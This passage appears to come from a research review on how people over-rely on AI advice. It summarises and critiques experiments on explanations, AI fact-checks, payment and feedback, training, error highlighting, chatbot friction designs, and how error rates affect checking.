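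An explanation can also seem helpful without describing the model well. Sun's thesis compares two ways of generating explanations of a model's uncertainty. The explanations from one method kept closer to the phrases that had influenced the model and reflected its uncertainty more faithfully, but people rated those from the other as more helpful.

These results don't overturn the 2023 findings. Explanations did not significantly increase overreliance, but a rough confidence interval for the effect of the verdict explanation runs from 5 points less overreliance to 13 points more. Everyone could also check the evidence, and all but three people opened some. That is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw with links to outside pages, probably because the evidence was short and on the same screen. No group saw an explanation without evidence, the condition that misled people most in 2023.

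People with both explanations and evidence followed wrong verdicts much less often in this experiment than in the earlier one, where the rate was 57%. The difference is probably due to the experiment's design rather than the newer model. Participants could choose "Do more research", a safe way to reject a verdict without deciding whether the claim was true, and nobody had written these claims to fool them. Qwen2.5-14B is a mid-sized model, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to the most persuasive explanations current AI can produce.

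People accepted the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, and 64% of the time when they had not. The analysis does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the evidence may have exposed errors, or people may have turned to it when they already had doubts.

### How a good lie detector can fail its users

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested AI fact-checks on 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Their 2,159 American participants said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. The researchers produced the fact-checks by asking ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true.

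The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve discernment. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw the fact-checks than in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

| | Labelled true | Unsure | Labelled false |
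| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 (belief fell by 13 points) |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 (belief rose by 9 points) | 18 |

Belief did not change significantly for the other groups of headlines. The four true headlines labelled false make up a fifth of the true ones, so a 13-point fall in belief in them lowers discernment by about 2.6 points. The two false headlines labelled uncertain lower it by another 0.9 points. These 6 of the 40 headlines account for most of the measured drop in discernment.

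Readers may have been making a sensible inference when an "unsure" verdict from ChatGPT increased their belief in a headline. ChatGPT usually labelled false headlines as false, so a reader could take "unsure" as weak evidence that a headline was true. In this set, 13 of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict were true. But the inference fails for false headlines that the checker doesn't identify as false.

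ChatGPT correctly flagged 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%), but these warnings achieved little. The results for fact-checks written by people suggest why. Those fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but almost 16 of those points came from greater belief in true headlines. Belief in false headlines barely changed, even though the fact-checks were correct. Most of the possible improvement therefore lay in confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20.

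The comparison between human and AI fact-checks was unfair because the human ones were always right, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the data for the human fact-check group about a year after the rest. The comparison shows what clear and correct fact-checks can do, regardless of whether a human or an AI writes them.

ChatGPT may have struggled with true headlines because they were more recent, and it could not know about events after its training. A current model that searches the web should confirm many more of them. But mistakes on true headlines would matter more in an ordinary news feed than in this experiment, because most news is true. If 50 of 1,000 headlines were false and the checker had ChatGPT's error rates, it would label 45 false headlines and 190 true ones as false, so about four in five of its warnings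 would be wrong.

Another group could choose whether to see each fact-check. They opened slightly more than half, and their discernment was almost the same as the control group's. People who opened the fact-check on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labelled it false. The fact-check probably didn't cause this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have made up their minds first, opened the fact-check for confirmation, and ignored it when it didn't support their view.

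## Incentives, feedback and training, and whether gains last

Besides changing what people see on the screen, researchers have tried paying them for right answers, telling them when they were wrong, or training them beforehand. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined payment and feedback in one of three experiments with a chatbot that was often wrong. People who were paid and given feedback rejected twice as many of its wrong answers as people who got neither, but they still followed most of them.

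### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. A third of them had no AI. The others had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

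People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the AI got 46% of the questions right. People with access to the AI got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, including questions where they didn't open the chat.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. They counted a case as surrender whenever someone opened the chat and gave its wrong answer, without measuring how much the person scrutinized it. Like other one-stage designs, theirs didn't record an answer before people opened the chat, so the count includes anyone who reached the tempting wrong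 answer alone and opened the chat to confirm it.

The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. They could only mislead people who opened the chat, which happened on 52.8% of those questions, so the estimated drop among people who opened it was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). That is a large effect, but it accounts for only a third of the 80% who followed the wrong answer. Most of the other followers would probably have got the question wrong anyway.

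Having the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, because the AI's wrong answers cancelled much of the benefit of its right ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 20 points to 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

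Some of this trust was reasonable. People who have used ChatGPT have good reason to expect it to solve a short puzzle, and these participants had no warning that it would be wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave also tested whether haste makes people more likely to defer. In their second experiment, half of the 485 people had 30 seconds for each question. The time limit lowered accuracy on questions with the AI from 52% to 39%, but people followed the AI's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). An analysis of all three experiments together did find some increase in surrender under time pressure (p = 0.044).

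In that combined analysis, people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. In the nutrition experiment, they were more likely to follow them when they saw plain explanations. The nutrition advice appeared automatically, whereas people in the combined analysis could leave the chat window closed, and in the first experiment those high in need for cognition opened it less often. This may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because they also rejected more wrong answers after opening the window.

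### What payment and feedback changed

The third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The control group got neither. Everyone had the AI's help on all but one question, which measured how well they did alone.

| | Control | Payment and feedback |
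| --- | --- | --- |
| **When people opened the chat** | | |
| Followed the AI's right answers | 88% | 92% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answers | 80% | 58% |
| **Right answers on all questions** | | |
| No AI available | 42% | 64% |
| AI right | 69% | 81% |
| AI wrong | 31% | 46% |

With payment and feedback, people followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they did not just become more cautious. Both changes were significant. By the formula given earlier, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, one of the largest gains in discrimination in this literature.

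It is less clear that people became better at judging the AI, because they also became much better at solving the puzzles without it. Anyone who can solve a puzzle can tell whether the AI's answer is right. Compared with working alone, a wrong answer from the AI lowered accuracy by 12 points in the control group and by 19 points in the group with payment and feedback. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that payment and feedback made wrong answers less harmful. The gap in accuracy between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong also barely changed, from 38 points to 36.

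People who received payment and feedback got 63% of the questions right with the AI and 64% on the question without it, so the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, no longer helped them.

Confidence improved less than accuracy. This time participants rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although they answered 38% of questions correctly when it was wrong and 74% when it was right. Payment and feedback did not significantly change their confidence (p = 0.066). Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

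The experiment can't show whether payment or feedback did more, because the same people got both. Payment could have been enough, as a larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments without any feedback. Feedback could also have worked by itself, since someone who copies the AI's answer and then learns that it was wrong has a reason to check the next one. The two should differ in timing, because payment can help from the first question and feedback only from the second. An experiment with four groups (neither, payment only, feedback only and both) would separate their effects more directly.

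### Do explanations work better with feedback?

Studies of AI advice rarely give people outcome feedback, which tells them the right answer or whether their own was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that studies without this feedback underestimate how well people could work with AI.

They started from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covered 74 studies and compared the performance of people and AI together with that of the better of the two alone. The difference is called synergy. If people get 60% right alone, the AI gets 80% and the two together get 75%, the AI has helped the people, but synergy is negative. Synergy was negative on average but tended to be positive where people were better than the AI. Explanations from the AI made no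 clear difference.

Berger and colleagues reexamined the same studies and recorded which ones had given people a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 questions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 estimates of synergy.

The table shows the pooled results from the May 2026 revision in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value. A Bayes factor of 21 means the data are 21 times as likely if feedback is related to synergy as if it is not.

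| | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |

Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The evidence is much stronger for studies where the AI gave explanations, in which synergy was clearly negative without feedback and probably positive with it. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because a list of highlighted words may mean little at first, but someone who keeps finding out whether the AI was right could learn which highlights tend to come with mistakes.

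But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not. The studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the task or how hard participants tried. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the pattern stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The most striking result, for explanations combined with feedback, is based on 24 estimates from just four studies, one of which covered three different tasks. A later version of the paper is titled *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which fits the evidence better.

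Higher synergy does not necessarily mean that people catch more errors, either. If the AI is better than its users, feedback can raise their scores by leading them to follow the AI more often. In three datasets that recorded every answer, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with a better AI if they had useful signals to learn from.

However, most of the studies report only averages over a whole session, including the early questions, when people had not yet had much feedback. The benefit after practice could therefore be larger than these averages suggest.

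In ordinary use, feedback often comes late or not at all. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and someone who copies a false date from a chatbot may never find out. Feedback is much easier to give in a training exercise, where the trainer already knows the answers.

### An exercise in finding the AI's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such an exercise with 234 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. They judged ten reviews, each before and after seeing the AI's verdict, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted. The AI was right about eight of the reviews.

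Three quarters of the participants then did a debugging exercise. For each of eight more reviews, they corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the AI's verdict was right. They then learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they had missed. The control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Finally, everyone judged another ten reviews, and the AI was again right about eight of them.

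He and colleagues expected the exercise to give people a more accurate idea of how good the AI was and to improve how they relied on it, but it did neither.

| Debugging groups | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to right advice (RLR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 64% | 61% |
| Right final answers | 67% | 63% |

The fall in accuracy was significant, but the exercise may not have caused it. The change did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group, and people may have been tired, since the study took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

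If the exercise did do harm, its design is a likely reason. The AI was wrong on half of the eight training reviews but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the exercise seriously would have learned to trust it too little. Participants were already underestimating the AI before the exercise, guessing that it had been right on six of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight. The exercise had them practice finding fault with the AI when they needed to learn when to follow it.

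The order of the examples may also have mattered. In the group that saw the AI's worst performances first, the rate of switching to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. In the group that saw its best performances first, 14 people got at least 80% of the last ten reviews right without simply copying the AI, compared with nine in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group. None of the differences between the groups was significant. He and colleagues advise against opening with the AI's failures but don't rule out that another kind of debugging exercise could work. One obvious version to try would keep the AI's error rate the same in training as in later use.

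### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Eight reviews are very little training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and could choose to read recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer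 came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who saw only unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These figures average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

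The comparison group had good advice, so part of that loss comes from doctors missing useful help rather than from overreliance. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy with wrong AI advice was 40 points lower than with correct advice, but only 14 points lower than with no AI. The doctors' trial had no group without AI, so the two effects can't be separated there.

The trial shows that flawed advice can do considerable damage even after doctors have taken a substantial course. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it before the test and others afterwards.

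### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

Help may improve people's judgments only while they have it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Sixty-seven people completed three online sessions, two weeks apart, in which they judged whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a photo with a headline or caption, and AI had generated the fake ones.

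In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed each one with a chatbot, which looked up the headline on the web, examined the image and argued for the right answer. After the discussion, they judged the item again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong, so the study tested whether people learn from accurate help, not whether they notice an AI's mistakes.

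The conversations immediately raised accuracy on the items discussed by an average of 21 points. In 81% of the conversations where people were wrong at first, they changed their answer.

The best measure of lasting skill is how people did at the start of the later sessions, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. Compared with the start of the first session, they were 3 points more accurate in the second and 7 points less accurate in the third. Neither difference was significant. The confidence interval for the change over the month runs from 15 points worse to 2 points better, so a worthwhile gain is unlikely.

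Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session did fall significantly, and was 15 points lower in the third session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. Accuracy on real items did not rise, so people were not just calling more items real.

Rani and colleagues take this to suggest that using AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. But people made these judgments minutes after several conversations with the chatbot, and they did better when they came back two weeks later. That looks more like fatigue or a temporary drop in effort than a lost skill. The researchers also divided their 49 items among the sessions, so the fakes in the last session may have been harder to spot. The study had no group that did all three sessions without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the decline was unrelated to AI. It provides decent evidence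 that the conversations did not teach a lasting skill, but its evidence that they damaged people's ability to detect misinformation is weak.

Many participants thought they had learned something. The researchers classed 27% as "progressive learners", who were sceptical in the first session but more confident in the AI by the last. One said at first that the chatbot had taught them nothing, but four weeks later said it had taught them to compare several credible sources. Another participant gave an account closer to the measured result, saying that the chatbot had done the checking while they were "fairly passive".

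The chatbot's style may have been part of the problem, since it was meant to persuade people rather than teach them. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting new fakes afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), and somewhat worse during the conversation. This fits the idea that people learn more when they do some of the work. But people whose chatbot had asked how confident they were, which is also a kind of reflection prompt, did worse afterwards (r = −0.42, p = 0.003). The researchers compared many features of the conversations, so a few such correlations could easily appear by chance. The chatbot's choice of questions also depended on what people had said to it, so neither correlation shows that the questions made the difference. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions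 or one that gives answers, and test them again weeks later without it.

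## Checking in workplaces and everyday conversations

Most of the experiments so far used short questions that participants had no reason to care about beyond a small payment. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) reports an experiment closer to ordinary work, which MIT researchers ran with the consulting firm Accenture. It involved 140 of Accenture's research professionals, according to Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024).

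They had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. Each person received drafts from ChatGPT, along with the prompts behind them, and could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source. Some people also saw colored highlighting:

- Orange marked statements that might be untrue.
- Blue marked information that was in the prompt but missing from the draft, listed below the text.
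- Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases and public sources, and so was probably correct.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time on the first summary | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time on the second summary | – | not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed 31% more errors in the first summary than people with it, and 10% more in the second. The article doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The 31% difference could mean missing about 52% of the errors instead of 40%, or about 13% instead of 10%.

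Highlighting no longer helped people find omissions when it also covered correct text, and they took much longer to finish. Marking only errors and omissions looks like the better design, although it may also have slowed people down. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so even a sizable increase in time might not have been statistically significant.

Accenture had not built a tool that could find these errors by itself, and the researchers made the highlights with a mixture of algorithms and human work. The trial therefore shows what good highlights could achieve, as the tests with edit probabilities did for code. Even with a list of what was missing, people found only about half of the omissions. Some may have decided that the missing information didn't belong in a summary.

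The researchers also planted errors that they did not highlight, but the article does not report results for these separately. Those results could have shown whether highlighting made people more alert in general or only drew their attention to the marked text.

People in all three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of which errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes the lead researcher, Renée Gosline, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. But equal ratings can't show overconfidence without a measure of how good people were at finding errors. The highlights may have pointed out errors without teaching people anything, in which case the benefit would end once the tool was removed.

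### What people write back to a chatbot

Recorded conversations show how people respond to chatbots outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user message that followed each one. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of chats that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats recorded.

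A language model sorted the users' messages. Suppose a chatbot cites an official notice and says that applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the date appears in the notice is checking, and one who replies that the date in the notice is Monday is challenging. A user who carries on without questioning the date is accepting. Biswas and Lin count checking and challenging as scrutiny.

Of the 368,644 replies to an answer with something to check, 28.7% scrutinized the answer. In a sample of the model's labels, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many cases of scrutiny the model missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

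Software detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, though about a third of these detections may have been wrong. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address.

Users were somewhat more likely to question an answer that invoked an authority, expressed uncertainty or suggested checking. When an answer suggested checking, the odds that users checked it rather than accepting it were 23% higher, and the odds that they challenged it were 24% higher. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds of checking and challenging were 10% and 4% higher, respectively. The association was stronger for partial refusals, where the odds were 83% and 109% higher.

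These features were still poor predictors of what a user would do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59.

The associations also cannot show that a feature caused people to check. A hard question may lead both the chatbot to express uncertainty and the user to doubt the answer. Someone who cares about evidence may ask for links at the start and then ask about them later. To test whether the feature itself causes checking, researchers would have to add or remove it at random.

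The records also do not show whether an answer was right, or whether the user opened a link or searched elsewhere. Someone who confirms the deadline on the agency's website and then continues the conversation counts as accepting the answer, while someone who leaves without replying is not counted.

Scrutiny rates varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had rates above 70%. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One reason may be that users can see something is wrong when code doesn't run, but get no such signal from a false sentence in an essay.

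### Slowing down every exchange

If few people question a chatbot's answers without being prompted, the chatbot could make its answers less convenient to accept. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of doing this. Each of 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of the six designs.

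| Design | What the user had to do | Rise in feeling of ownership (five-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply again every 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
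| Elenchus | Write from the chatbot's questions, since it gave no answers | 2.25 |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, every design made people feel that the writing was more their own, but also took more time and effort. People spent 3.15 minutes on a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and about twice as long with Think Multiplier. On average, all six designs took longer than writing without AI, so the chatbot no longer saved time on these short tasks.

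Some people found ways around the restrictions. One padded prompts for Think Multiplier with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had already written. Chen and Gero had blocked prompts that repeated the same sentence, but that didn't stop either of them. In Timer Lockout, one participant stopped relying on the chatbot's replies and wrote the paragraph alone. At work, people could also open a different chatbot, so an hour-long study probably understates how often they would get around the restrictions.

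Other adaptations kept people involved in the writing. With Less is More, people sent an average of 6.04 messages instead of 2.13. One person asked for a thesis, then a claim, then an explanation, and then some evidence.

The study didn't measure error detection, and people can feel responsible for a paragraph that contains factual errors. Its memory test may indicate which designs keep people's attention on the text. All six designs except User Echo significantly improved people's recall of what they had written. User Echo is the closest to the forcing function of deciding first, but after people had contributed an idea, the chatbot could still give them finished prose to adopt. Ashktorab and colleagues likewise found that writing a reply first did not always keep people from adopting the AI's mistakes.

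### Doubting an answer and then accepting it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people used the mouse and keyboard. They gave 77 people a chatbot with seeded errors and three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They told the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

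Software grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared the groups by how much misinformation ended up in people's work. They found five patterns:

- People who kept more errors in their travel plans copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who relied less on the chatbot's errors often read the task carefully before using it.
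- In the ranking task, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- In the summary task, people who overrelied moved large blocks of text, while others corrected particular words and phrases.
- Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

Given the last pattern, the 28.7% scrutiny rate in the conversation data probably overstates how often people check in a way that could expose an error. Someone who questions the same chatbot gets a second answer from the source that made the mistake. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". Another message in this group pointed out that there is no air on the moon. Biswas and Lin would count that as a challenge, but here such messages went with more overreliance.

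The patterns are more leads for further research than established warning signs. Four of the five came from a single task each. The link with copying is partly automatic, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph keeps any errors in it. The software also analysed overlapping stretches of activity from the same people, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Liu and colleagues suggest using the patterns to time interventions, such as highlighting names and numbers as someone pastes them. But they say they don't yet have enough data to predict overreliance.

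People can also know that AI makes mistakes and still not suspect the answer in front of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or other organisation. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the paper's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism.

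One of these studies tried to discredit AI as a source of information. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims influenced them as much as before. In another study, telling people where an AI tends to fail worked better and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that specific guidance like this is more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is still limited. They also found few field studies of organisations' own chatbots.

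*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Some mentioned checking answers that looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but a plausible false answer does neither.

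Plausible mistakes are also a problem when an AI agent carries out a whole task by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect without any on-screen warning. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to help people find errors. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Like the assumptions prompt that Ghosh and colleagues tested, this interface directs people's attention to what the AI took for granted. The results are another reason not to judge such designs by users'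 confidence.

### When errors become rare

Experimenters typically make the AI wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. Leading models are now wrong far less often than that on easy questions, as Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026.

They still guess when they lack a fact, however, according to tests by the firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026). How much this matters depends on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a user's questions correctly. On the rest, one gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the other 5%, and otherwise they decline to answer. Of the answers they give, about 29% of the first model's would be wrong and about 3% of the second's. The error rates in experiments could therefore be realistic for a model that often guesses at obscure facts, but they are much too high for easy everyday questions.

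Older research on automation suggests that people will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that researchers have used the word "complacency" to describe people missing more failures when a machine is more reliable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a similar prevalence effect in visual search. People looking for something rare, such as a cancerous blood cell, tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more of what they are looking for.

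A field experiment found a similar pattern with AI advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that some of them used. According to the abstract on Innovation Growth Lab's website, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically.

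This reversal can't continue as AI approaches perfection. Someone who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, even without paying attention. Inattention does the most harm when the AI is good enough that people stop checking but still makes mistakes they could have caught.

People respond to AI error rates, though perhaps weakly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people each saw an AI make ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If people had expected the AI to keep failing at the same rate, the bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first group and the last,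 but they fell by only 6. The smaller drop may be sensible, because ten attempts are few and success also depended on the participants' own prompts. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not how carefully people would check its work.

Even if people stayed just as vigilant, adding friction would be less worthwhile if AI errors became rarer. Suppose a reflection prompt adds 30 seconds to every answer and helps people catch an extra fifth of the AI's errors, about the gain in correct ingredients from cognitive forcing in the nutrition experiment. People would spend more time for each extra error they caught as errors became rarer, because the prompt would still add 30 seconds to every answer.

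| AI's error rate | Answers per extra error caught | Time spent on prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 25% | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 2% | 250 | about 2 hours |
| 0.2% | 2,500 | about 21 hours |

It may be worth spending two hours to avoid a fake citation in court, but not to avoid a wrong answer in a quiz. The prompt could also do more harm than good, as in the break-even calculation for the logic questions. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 answers contain 20 mistakes, and the prompt would help people catch four more of them. If it also made people reject 1% of the right answers, they would lose about ten.

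Showing the prompt only on the answers most likely to be wrong would improve these figures. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that hallucinations cluster around the limits of a model's knowledge. If the overall error rate were 2% and a tool could pick out the 10% of answers that contained 80% of the errors, 16% of those answers would contain errors. Catching each extra error would then take about 16 minutes instead of two hours. But the tool would have to predict where the model tends to fail, and users might assume that answers without a prompt were safe.

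The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Kelley and colleagues suggest that how much people are inclined to check may change as mistakes become rarer or subtler, and some of their survey respondents already felt less need to check because they trusted the AI. Participants who see the AI fail on every second question have more reason to stay alert, so experiments may understate overreliance in everyday use. On the other hand, respondents said they checked more when a mistake could embarrass them or reach a client. Few experiments have such consequences for participants, so they may instead overstate overreliance.

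In Huang and Hong's small study, two of the 30 verdicts were wrong, an error rate closer to everyday ones than in most studies. Testing a reflection prompt at still lower rates would take a very large experiment. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, researchers would need about 33,000 decisions to collect 663 cases of wrong advice, as many as the nutrition experiment used. A company that already records how its employees edit AI drafts could reach that number by giving the prompt to a randomly chosen half of those employees.
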